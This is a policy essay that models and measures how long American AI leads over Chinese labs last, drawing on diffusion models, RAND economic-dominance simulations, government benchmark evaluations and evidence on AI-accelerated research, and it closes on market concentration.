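A bigger lead speeds up the leader through each loop, but it also speeds up the follower through diffusion, because the follower has more to copy. The lead grows if the first effect is stronger.

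### A worked example

Suppose that the leader's capability rises by 1 unit a month, and that the follower's own research raises its capability by 0.6 units a month. Diffusion also closes a fraction d of the gap between them each month. The gap, G, then changes at this rate:

monthly change in G = 1 − 0.6 − d × G = 0.4 − d × G

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for the United States and China.

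The gap stops changing when it reaches 0.4/d. If d is 0.1, it settles at 4 units, and if d is 0.05, at 8 units. The follower then gains 0.6 units a month from its own research and 0.4 from diffusion, which matches the leader's 1 unit a month, so it never catches up. At that pace, a gap of 4 units is a lead of four months.

Now suppose that better AI speeds up the leader's research, so that every unit of the gap adds 0.07 units a month to the leader's speed:

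monthly change in G = 0.4 + 0.07 × G − d × G = 0.4 − (d − 0.07) × G

When d is 0.1, the gap still settles, but near 13 units instead of 4. When d is 0.05, the feedback adds more to the gap than diffusion removes, so the gap grows without limit. The table shows what happens if the two countries start with no gap.

| d | Settled gap, no feedback | Settled gap, with feedback | Gap after 1 year, with feedback | Gap after 5 years, with feedback | Long-run lead in months, with feedback |
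|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.10 | 4.0 | 13.3 | 4.0 | 11.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.08 | 5.0 | 40.0 | 4.5 | 18.0 | 10.5 |
| 0.05 | 8.0 | No limit | 5.4 | 46.4 | 16.8 |

A restriction on access to models lowers d, and its effect depends on how close d already is to the threshold of 0.07. Cutting d from 0.20 to 0.18 raises the settled gap only from 3.1 to 3.6 units. A cut of the same size from 0.10 to 0.08 triples the gap, from 13.3 to 40 units, and one from 0.08 to 0.06 lets the gap grow without limit. If d is already below 0.07, the leader pulls away even without the restriction, but the restriction makes this happen faster.

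Early on, it would be hard to tell which side of the threshold a country is on. After one year, the gap is 4.0 units if d is 0.10 and 5.4 if d is 0.05, a difference that a benchmark could easily miss. After five years, the gaps are 11 and 46 units.

The last column of the table shows that a gap in capability can grow forever while the lead in months levels off. If d is 0.05, the lead approaches 17 months, because the follower also speeds up as it absorbs part of a growing gap. Aschenbrenner argues similarly that a lead in military technology may stay at a year or two while each year of lead becomes worth more.

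Chip controls mainly affect a different number, the speed of the follower's own research. With d at 0.10, cutting that speed from 0.6 to 0.5 units a month raises the settled gap from 13.3 to 16.7 units. In this example, slowing the follower's research can't make the gap grow without limit, however large the cut. Chip controls could do that only if the follower also needed the chips to copy the leader, which Anthropic says is true of distillation.

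### How much of a follower's progress comes from the leader?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) uses the same diffusion term in a model of two countries that race or agree to pause. The follower advances through its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month. If both countries do research at constant speeds, the gap settles at the difference between those speeds divided by that fraction, like the 0.4/d above.

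Gan sets the fraction at 10.6 percent a month, close to the 0.1 in the example, but Gan's follower depends much more on the leader. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start in Gan. In the example without feedback, it supplies 40 percent once the gap has settled.

Gan derived both figures from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. The group judged that the follower is four to eight months behind and would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. The catch-up time is longer than the lag because diffusion fades as the gap closes. In the worked example without feedback, a leader that stopped when it was 4 units ahead would stay ahead for 5.1 months, not 4. A follower six months behind would need a full year only if most of its progress came from the leader.

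The result is sensitive to the assumed lead. In a simplified version of the model with constant research speeds, diffusion accounts for 94 percent of the follower's progress if the lead is four months, but only 58 percent if it is eight months.

Gan also estimates how much several changes would lengthen the 12 months that the follower needs to catch a stopped leader:

- halving diffusion lengthens them to 14.9 months;
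- cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens them to 13.5 months;
- halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens them to 13.3 months.

Diffusion therefore has the largest effect of the three, at least for changes of this size. But a ban on access to models would probably not halve diffusion, since techniques would still spread in other ways. Based on Gan's numbers, such a ban would add less than three months to the lead.

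In Gan's model, AI also speeds up AI research. With the same amount of compute, research in both countries is ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning. This does not make the lead grow steadily, because the follower's research speeds up in the same way a few months later. When both countries race at full speed, the lead, measured as the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped, falls to 9.9 months at one point.

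Gan mainly studies how long an agreement to pause could last. During a pause, the capability gap stays the same but compute keeps growing, so the later a follower secretly resumed its research, the faster it would catch up. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The leader therefore has less and less time to notice and respond, and must pay for more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating.

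In Gan's baseline example, this happens after 18.9 months. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the agreement can last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These dates depend on payoffs Gan chose for illustration, so the direction of the changes is more informative than the dates.

An agreement is harder to sustain when the two sides are nearly equal. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the baseline cost of monitoring. A country that wants a pause therefore has some reason to value a lead, especially one in compute.

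### RAND's model of economic dominance

Gan follows the capability of frontier models. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, follows national income, and adds the feedback loops through deployment and hardware. The model contains two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and has three main variables:

- x, the gap in the quality of their technology;
- z, the gap in how widely they deploy AI;
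- h, the gap in their hardware for running it.

All three are natural logarithms of ratios, so a value of 0.7 means that the leader is about twice as good as the follower on that measure. The gaps change each year as follows:

- change in x = φ + λx × x + β × min(z, h)
- change in z = ξ + ρ × x + λz × z − τ × max(z − h, 0)
- change in h = ψ + μ × y + λh × h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades. Each of the three gaps has its own λ term, and the gap closes on its own if λ is negative and widens on its own if λ is positive. The term λx plays the same role as 0.07 − d in the worked example, except that Sytsma measures time in years.

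The other terms link the gaps to one another. Deployment improves technology at rate β because developers learn from use, and better technology encourages deployment at rate ρ. Higher income pays for more hardware at rate μ. The term τ holds deployment back when it exceeds the available hardware, and only AI that the hardware can run contributes to learning.

The income gap, y, equals 0.3 times the gap in ordinary capital per person plus 0.7 times the sum of x and z. When hardware is scarce, h replaces z in this sum. Capital can adjust quickly or slowly, and hardware can be plentiful or scarce, which gives four cases:

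| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts quickly | Technology and deployment alone decide whether the gap grows | Scarcity slows the leader, unless its income buys new hardware fast enough |
| Capital adjusts slowly | The same conditions decide, but the income gap opens later | Technology, hardware and capital decide together |

When hardware is plentiful, the gaps close after the head start has faded if λx + λz is negative and λx × λz is greater than β × ρ. The second condition means that the natural tendency of the gaps to close must outweigh the loop between technology and deployment.

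Sytsma illustrates the second condition with a case in which λx and λz are both −0.2, so each gap would close fairly quickly on its own. But β and ρ are both 0.9. Their product is 0.81, far more than the 0.04 from multiplying λx and λz, so the leader pulls away even though its technology spreads.

The model thus has three routes to dominance:

- **Intelligence explosion:** λx is positive, so a lead in technology widens itself.
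- **Development flywheel:** deployment improves technology, which increases deployment, faster than diffusion closes the gaps.
- **Hardware moat:** the leader spends its extra income on hardware, which allows more deployment and learning, and so raises its income further.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 combinations of parameters and recorded how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If two countries start with equal incomes, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio in time.

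Between 39 and 62 percent of the runs reached this threshold, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly capital adjusted. The gaps closed in roughly another fifth. In the rest, the gaps kept growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only 30 percent richer than the follower.

An intelligence explosion occurred in 96 percent of the runs that reached the threshold. The hardware moat accounted for 80 runs and the development flywheel for only 2, because a leader that deploys AI quickly soon runs short of hardware. According to the summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 14.5 years without an intelligence explosion and about 10 years with one, though some runs with one took only three.

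The "40 to 60 percent" figure depends heavily on how many of the simulation's runs include an intelligence explosion, so it should not be read as the probability that one country will come to dominate the world economy. Sytsma draws λx evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs, a lead in technology widens itself by assumption. About 78 percent of those runs (1,942) reached the threshold, compared with about 5 percent (82) of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who accepts the rest of the model but thinks there is a one-in-five chance of self-widening leads should put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20 percent.

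The highest value of λx is also questionable. Sytsma starts from published estimates that automating AI research would make AI software progress three to six times as fast, and uses four. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in general and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after imitation. The calculation is for a case in which only the leader has automated its research. If the follower did the same a few months later, much of the advantage would be temporary.

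This calculation also has a mathematical problem. A laboratory that works four times as fast as its rival adds a constant amount to the logarithmic gap each year. In the model, the term λx makes the gap grow in proportion to its size, so the leader's speed advantage keeps increasing as it pulls ahead. That requires AI to keep improving AI research without diminishing returns, a much stronger assumption than a one-time speed-up.

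At the other end of the range, diffusion may be too slow. If λx is −0.30, a gap in technology takes 2.3 years to halve, whereas Gan's diffusion rate would halve a gap in capability in about six and a half months. The two rates are not quite comparable, because Sytsma's covers technology across a whole economy and is based on how quickly the results of past research lose their value. But if AI techniques spread anywhere near as fast as Gan assumes, the leader would need much stronger feedback to pull away in many of the runs where it now does.

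Sytsma is open about much of this. The values of β and ρ have no precedent, so the simulation draws them from the whole range between 0 and 1. Sytsma also acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would grow very large but stay finite. The study is most useful as a list of the ways a lead could grow and of the quantities someone would need to measure to find out whether it is growing.

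### Could the follower stop it?

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting when the leader became five times richer. In "full-stack denial", the follower obstructs the leader's access to advanced compute and its efforts to turn income into more hardware. In "ecosystem containment", it keeps the leader's AI out of other markets through technical standards, procurement rules and limits on access to platforms. The table shows the percentage of hundredfold gaps that each response prevented.

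| Follower's response | Intelligence explosion? | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Yes | 3.0 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Full-stack denial | No | 30.1 | 67.5 | 92.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | Yes | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | No | 9.6 | 14.5 | 19.3 |

Even strong denial usually failed to prevent a hundredfold gap during an intelligence explosion, and when it failed, it delayed the gap by only 1.3 years on average. Denial worked better when the follower acted earlier, preventing about a quarter of these gaps. It worked well without an intelligence explosion, but that result comes from only about 80 runs.

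In Sytsma's tests, the country that is behind uses denial against the country that is ahead. Sytsma did not test what happens when a leader withholds its technology from a follower. If the United States leads, the results apply to what China might do to slow it down, and the 92.8 percent is not evidence for American export controls, even though those controls resemble full-stack denial.

The equations suggest that withholding models would raise λx by slowing diffusion. If λx was only slightly negative, this could turn a closing gap into a growing one, as it does near the threshold in the worked example. If λx was strongly negative or already positive, withholding would change only how fast the gap closes or grows.

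A follower would also probably be unable to carry out full-stack denial. A country with a fifth of its rival's income would need to control something the rival cannot make or buy elsewhere.

### What the model leaves out

The model has only two blocs, with no alliances and no trade in goods or services between them. In reality, other countries could sell chips to the follower, buy its models or pass on the leader's techniques. Any of these would help the follower, but allies could also strengthen the leader.

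Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task, so a shortage of workers never stops additional AI from raising output. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that a country gains less from additional AI while human work still matters. This weakens the feedback through deployment at first, but the weakening fades as AI takes over more of the work. The need for human workers could therefore delay dominance without ruling it out. The model also assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want.

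Finally, the model measures income, not power. A country 100 times richer than its rival could outspend it on almost anything, but a poor country with nuclear weapons can still deter a rich one. Sytsma leaves open how economic dominance would translate into military or political dominance.

The economic leader also does not have to be the country with the best models. The summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* mentions China's ability to deploy AI and build infrastructure on a large scale as a possible source of advantage that does not depend on frontier models. In that case, keeping American models from China would do little to weaken the feedback through deployment and hardware.

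### Does AI already speed up AI research?

The case for a growing lead depends mostly on a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers build better AI. The best public figures on this loop come from OpenAI, which has measured how its researchers use AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a human in its research organisation. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the humans. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

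OpenAI published newer figures in November, in the second instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, four times the amount in mid-August. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

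OpenAI probably benefits from using so much AI, and a success rate that doubles in seven months is fast progress. But these figures measure the work that goes into research rather than how much the models improve, and OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than these measures. More compute was also available this year, which makes it harder to attribute the extra experiments to agents. People also still direct much of the work. In the six months before September, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and agents did very little high-level planning.

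The Institute for Progress (IFP) reviewed the wider evidence after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for the means to pace automated AI research, and found good support for the claim that automation is increasing. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. METR, which tests AI models, forecasts that AI will be able to do more than 99 percent of AI research and development tasks by 2032.

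IFP found much less evidence that automation had made models improve faster. Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest that its Mythos models started a steeper trend, but independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP's caution here is credible because a clear acceleration would have helped its case for extending the US lead through tighter chip controls and action against distillation.

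It also raises the possibility that further improvements would become harder about as quickly as AI made researchers more productive, so fully automated research would only keep progress at its present pace. In that case, a country that fell behind in automation might slow down, but the leader's progress would not accelerate.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with benchmark-based forecasts of the length of task a model can complete 80 percent of the time. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

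Naam's comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend benchmark results directly to research. It is weaker evidence about whether AI is speeding up research, because an assistant that reliably finishes only short tasks can save a researcher a lot of time if they run many copies at once, as many researchers at OpenAI now do.

### Compute and experiments as limits

The slowest part of a research project limits how fast the whole project can go. If a laboratory spends half its time waiting for experiments to run, an AI that did everything else instantly would only double its pace. A more capable AI would increase the pace further only if it made the experiments quicker or reduced the number needed.

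OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and thinks compute may become a more important limit as others disappear. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model after finding early signs of dangerous hacking abilities. The chips allocated to training models of that class fell by 59 percent in the following week, but researchers quickly shifted chips to work on other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. This supports OpenAI's view of compute, because one would expect such a shift in a laboratory with more experiments than chips to run them on.

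Gan builds in a similar limit by assuming that quadrupling the compute for research only doubles its speed. IFP adds that AI companies may run short of data, and that progress on problems with answers a computer can check, such as mathematics, may not carry over to messier work.

If compute is the main limit, AI will speed up research less, and a lead is less likely to grow on its own. But the lead may be easier to keep, as Anthropic argues, because chips are harder to copy than algorithms. This supports controls on chips much more than controls on access to models.

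Access to models matters more if AI begins to speed up research significantly. A Chinese laboratory that can use the best American models for its research would also move faster, so cutting it off would widen the gap between the two countries. The size of this effect depends on how much better the American models are than the alternatives available in China.

The leader's greatest advantage may come from models it has not released. IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it offers to the public. A company that keeps its best research model to itself already denies it to rivals without any government restriction.

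No published figure measures how much faster a leading laboratory works than one a few months behind, which is what 0.07 represents in the worked example. OpenAI's data cover only one company. If Chinese laboratories have sped up by a similar amount with their own agents, the American lead may not have grown at all.

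## How long do leads in model capability last?

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models two to eight months behind the best American ones. The estimates differ mostly because researchers measure the lead differently.

### Ways to measure a lead

The simplest way to measure a lead is to take a follower's score on a test and find when the leader first scored as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese models. It uses scores from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the closed models when it came out in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

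Leaders improve in jumps, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two of the leader's models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to measure the lag. Counting from the leader's model that scores just above the follower makes the lag look too short, and counting from the one just below makes it look too long. The blogger prefers to fit a smooth line through each side's scores and measure the distance between the lines.

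Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, according to an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. The gap was never shorter than four months, and it peaked at 14 because no Chinese model surpassed GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024. Epoch measures the gap each day as the time since the leading American model passed the level of the best Chinese model. The average therefore includes the wait between Chinese releases, which a figure taken on release day leaves out.

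The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, runs its own tests and analyses the results with a method from school examinations. It assumes that model i has an ability θᵢ, that task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and that the model solves the task with this probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

In its May evaluation, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. These scores are the ability estimates that best fit the test results, on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

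Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports the gap as a percentage instead. Business Today (2026) quotes its conclusion that the gap between the two countries "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model 2.7 percent ahead in March. But how much time a difference in scores represents depends on how fast scores on that test are improving.

All the estimates in months measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, but a policymaker wants to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two periods differ if the leader has just made an unusually large jump, or if the follower has begun to progress faster or slower than the leader did.

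### A worked case: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on the Progress Index. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first public model to reach that level, on 1 September 2026. The lag depends on which date one takes as the moment Moonshot caught up:

| Date | Event | Days since 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Moonshot launches hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro | 52 |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights | 64 |
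| 3 December | Raschka compares the leading models | 93 |

Customers who only wanted to use the model had to wait 52 days, and those who wanted to run it privately had to wait 64. Moonshot was 93 days behind in December, and that figure rises by one each day until a better open-weight model comes out. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

The lag also looks longer if counted from the last leading model that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, scored below 337, so this method could put the lag at up to 148 days on 4 November.

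How labs rank also depends on the index. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Moonshot's model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another Artificial Analysis index. In the same week, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index.

### What distorts the figures

An index that relies on public tests probably makes the lead look too short. Developers choose which results to publish, and they can train their models for well-known tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old, but CAISI, which chose its tests in advance and included unpublished ones, found a lag of eight months. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found that open models were four to six months behind on public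 tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. American developers can train for public tests too, but followers seem to benefit more from them.

A tester's choice of prompt can also make the follower look worse than it is. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, another Chinese developer, on mathematics problems using a prompt that Z.ai recommended. Without that prompt, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower.

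Public comparisons leave out models that laboratories have not released to the public, and Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic's partners had Claude Mythos Preview in April, two months before Fable 5 went on sale. When the US government delays an American release, the measured lead shrinks even though the laboratory has not slowed down. Chinese companies may also withhold models, so the gap between the best private American and Chinese models could be longer or shorter than the public one.

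Most estimates also barely account for reliability. In July, CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the Chinese model Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best American models succeeded in six or seven. If each attempt is independent, Kimi K3 needs 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success, and a model that succeeds seven times out of ten needs two. An estimate based only on whether a Chinese model can complete the task would miss this difference and suggest that China had caught up.

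A low price can make up for some of this. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, put the cost of one long attempt on such a network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But repeated attempts are less useful against a real target, because the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

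### Differences between skills

Some tests have become too easy to show a gap. The table compares GLM-5.2, released in June, with the best American score on each test in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Skill | Test | GLM-5.2 (%) | Best American model tested (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74.5 | 83.0 |
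| Software | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| Software | PortBench (unpublished) | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Hacking | CTF-Archive Diamond | 39.3 | 70.5 |
| Hacking | ExploitBench | 21.4 | 57.2 |

The mathematics problems are at high-school level, and nearly every recent model solves them all, so the scores cannot show whether China has caught up in harder mathematics. In software, the gap is 14 points on the public test but 38 on the unpublished one. The gap is smaller on the science tests, but scores on GPQA Diamond are also close to the maximum.

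GLM-5.2 scored far below the leading American models in hacking, but it was only about four months behind them. CAISI matched its hacking ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The gap in hacking scores was large because American models improved a great deal in those four months. AISI recorded some of the largest jumps it had ever seen when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April.

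The reception of Kimi K3 in July shows how much a model's standing can depend on the skill tested. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, building the parts of a website or app that users see. A week later, the British and American institutes reported that it had failed to take full control of the target program in any of 41 browser exploit tasks, while the most capable models succeeded in 20 on average.

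AISI had cautioned that its July estimate, a lag of four to seven months, did not predict whether open models would match the jumps of April. By the end of the year, one open model had come close to matching them. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found the two models about equal on three new simulated networks, with neither completing the hardest. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag in this case was about five months.

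### Is the gap closing?

Barry made a separate estimate for Epoch in October, based on GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks that models can complete. The table lists both with the other estimates.

| Date | Source | Comparison | Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models | Composite index, average | 3 |
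| December 2025 (latest data) | Epoch AI | China and United States | Composite index, average since 2023 | 7 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US frontier | Government tests, fitted trend | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models | Composite index, average since January | 4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US frontier | Government tests, closest earlier model | 6 (4 for hacking) |
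| July 2026 | AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | Government tests, closest earlier model | 4–7 |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open and closed models | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 |
| October 2026 | Barry | Open and closed models, hacking | Composite index for hacking | 6–7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | First date with an equal score | 3 (2 at release) |

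The gap between American and Chinese laboratories narrowed a lot before 2025. Chinese laboratories took 14 months to surpass GPT-4. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after OpenAI released it. DeepSeek released R1 a month later, 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview.

There has been no clear trend since. Epoch's estimate for open models rose from three months to four, while CAISI's for Chinese models fell from eight to six. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from between six and ten months in 2025 to between four and seven, then "broadly held". The LessWrong analysis found that the gap was smallest when R1 came out. Because these methods produce such different estimates, a change of one or two months in any one of them is weak evidence that the lead is growing or shrinking.

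Mozilla found that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla, even though it supports open-source AI, writes that the gap "resets every release cycle", meaning that open models close most of it and then a new closed model widens it again.

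The United States has kept its overall lead, although no single advantage has lasted. Every model at the top of Epoch's index from 2023 to 2025 was American, but a Chinese laboratory has usually matched each one in well under a year. This record is encouraging for a country that wants to stay ahead, but not for one that wants to keep a particular ability to itself for years.

### Will the compute gap widen it?

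The United States has a much larger lead in compute than in models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. If Huawei's output falls further behind Nvidia's, as Anthropic expects, the imbalance will grow.

Many analysts think the gap between models will eventually widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes the long-run outcome as depending more on economics than on ability, and predicts that closed laboratories will pull ahead in one area, possibly by training directly on user feedback.

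The record so far gives reason for doubt, because the compute gap has been large while the lead in models shrank and then levelled off. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that private AI investment in the United States was 23 times China's. Epoch estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 5 × 10^26 operations, and that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later, with about 4 × 10^24. Moonshot thus used less than a hundredth of the compute and came within 2.4 points of Grok 4 on Epoch's index, where 7 points corresponded to about three months of progress. Epoch calls the Grok figure speculative, and Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of compute for its score. But GPT-5, which scored 5 points more than the Moonshot model, also used about 16 times as much compute as that model.

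Copying lets a follower manage with less compute, and it also limits how much a larger compute advantage can extend the leader's lead. If four times the compute doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, then seven times the compute makes research 2.6 times as fast. In the earlier worked example, with a diffusion rate of 0.10 and no feedback, that difference in speed produces a stable lead of about six months, close to what researchers measure. Doubling the compute advantage to 14 times would add only about a month. It would add more if AI begins to speed up its own research, or if a shortage of chips also makes it harder for China to copy.

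### Abiri's argument and the reply

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that advantages in AI erode too quickly to justify sacrificing safety for them. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. Governments that are dropping safety rules for fear that a rival will get ahead expect a durable lead, but they accept lasting harm for a temporary one. The same reasoning counts against withholding models if doing so delays rivals only briefly and its drawbacks persist.

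Anthropic in effect replies that Chinese laboratories kept up by using American chips and models, so their record does not show how fast they would catch up without either. There is good evidence that chips have leaked into China and that China depends on this supply. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, and research showing that China is more exposed than the United States to chip supply disruptions. It is harder to establish how much Chinese laboratories have gained from distilling American models.

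The reply weakens Abiri's extrapolation, but its own prediction has not yet come true. If the chip controls were gradually taking effect, new Chinese models should come out further and further behind, but Moonshot's last two went from 95 days behind to 64. Amazon can buy American chips legally, yet its Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December, was 175 days behind when its weights came out, almost three times as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. This does not prove that chips are unimportant, since Amazon may not have wanted to give away its best work, but it does show that a company with poor access to chips can release a model closer to the frontier than a company with good access.

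Abiri reports a lead of 2 percent for early 2025, and Stanford's figure for March 2026 was slightly higher, at 2.7 percent. The two may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest a different reading of Abiri's figures, in which the lead shrank to a low level and then stayed there. One would expect this if followers get much of their progress from the leader and therefore struggle to pass it.

### When would a few months matter?

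A lead of a few months is valuable if the leader can finish something important in that time. Defence against hacking is the clearest example. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model that exploits them. Anthropic's partners had about seven months, from April, when they started using Mythos Preview, to November, when Moonshot published a model comparable to Mythos 5.

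Seven months gives a software company ample time to fix its own products but gives a hospital little time to replace old equipment. Attackers can also do damage with models well behind the frontier. In a controlled test, Epoch had GLM-5.3 write working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, by analyzing repairs that had not yet reached users. The relevant period there is the few days or weeks between a repair and its installation, and a better model does little for a defender if users do not update their browsers.

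A lead of months would matter if AI compressed years of research into that time, as Aschenbrenner predicts. It matters much less for projects that take years, such as designing and building a new aircraft, because the follower will have an equally good model long before the leader finishes.

A lead may or may not last long enough to buy time for safety. If the United States is eight months ahead, as CAISI estimated in May, a U.S. developer could spend six months on a control mechanism, as in Bostrom's example, and still be in front. If it is three months ahead, as Raschka found in December, the developer would lose first place halfway through unless its rivals also slowed down.

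## Does the best model capture most of the market?

No AI company has kept most of the market for long. A few companies earn most of the money, but the biggest seller has changed, and cheap models do well when buyers don't need the best one.

Several features can tip a market towards a single seller: high fixed costs with low marginal costs, network effects, feedback from users' data, switching costs, and control of assets that rivals need. AI models have some of these features much more clearly than others.

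### Fixed and marginal costs

A company's fixed costs stay the same however much it sells, and its marginal cost is the cost of serving one more customer. If fixed costs are high and marginal costs are low, the biggest seller has a large advantage. Suppose developing a product costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $10. A company with 100 million customers spends $20 per customer, and one with 10 million spends $110. But if serving each customer costs $200, the two companies spend $210 and $300, so the smaller one has a much better chance of surviving.

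Training a frontier model has a high fixed cost. The economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Jai Vipra put it at hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024, according to INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of their working paper. They regarded the cost of running a trained model as relatively low. Leicht disagrees in *Cut Off*, an essay on access to frontier AI, arguing that every new user takes up scarce chips and that leading developers have repeatedly had to reduce what they offer because they ran short of them.

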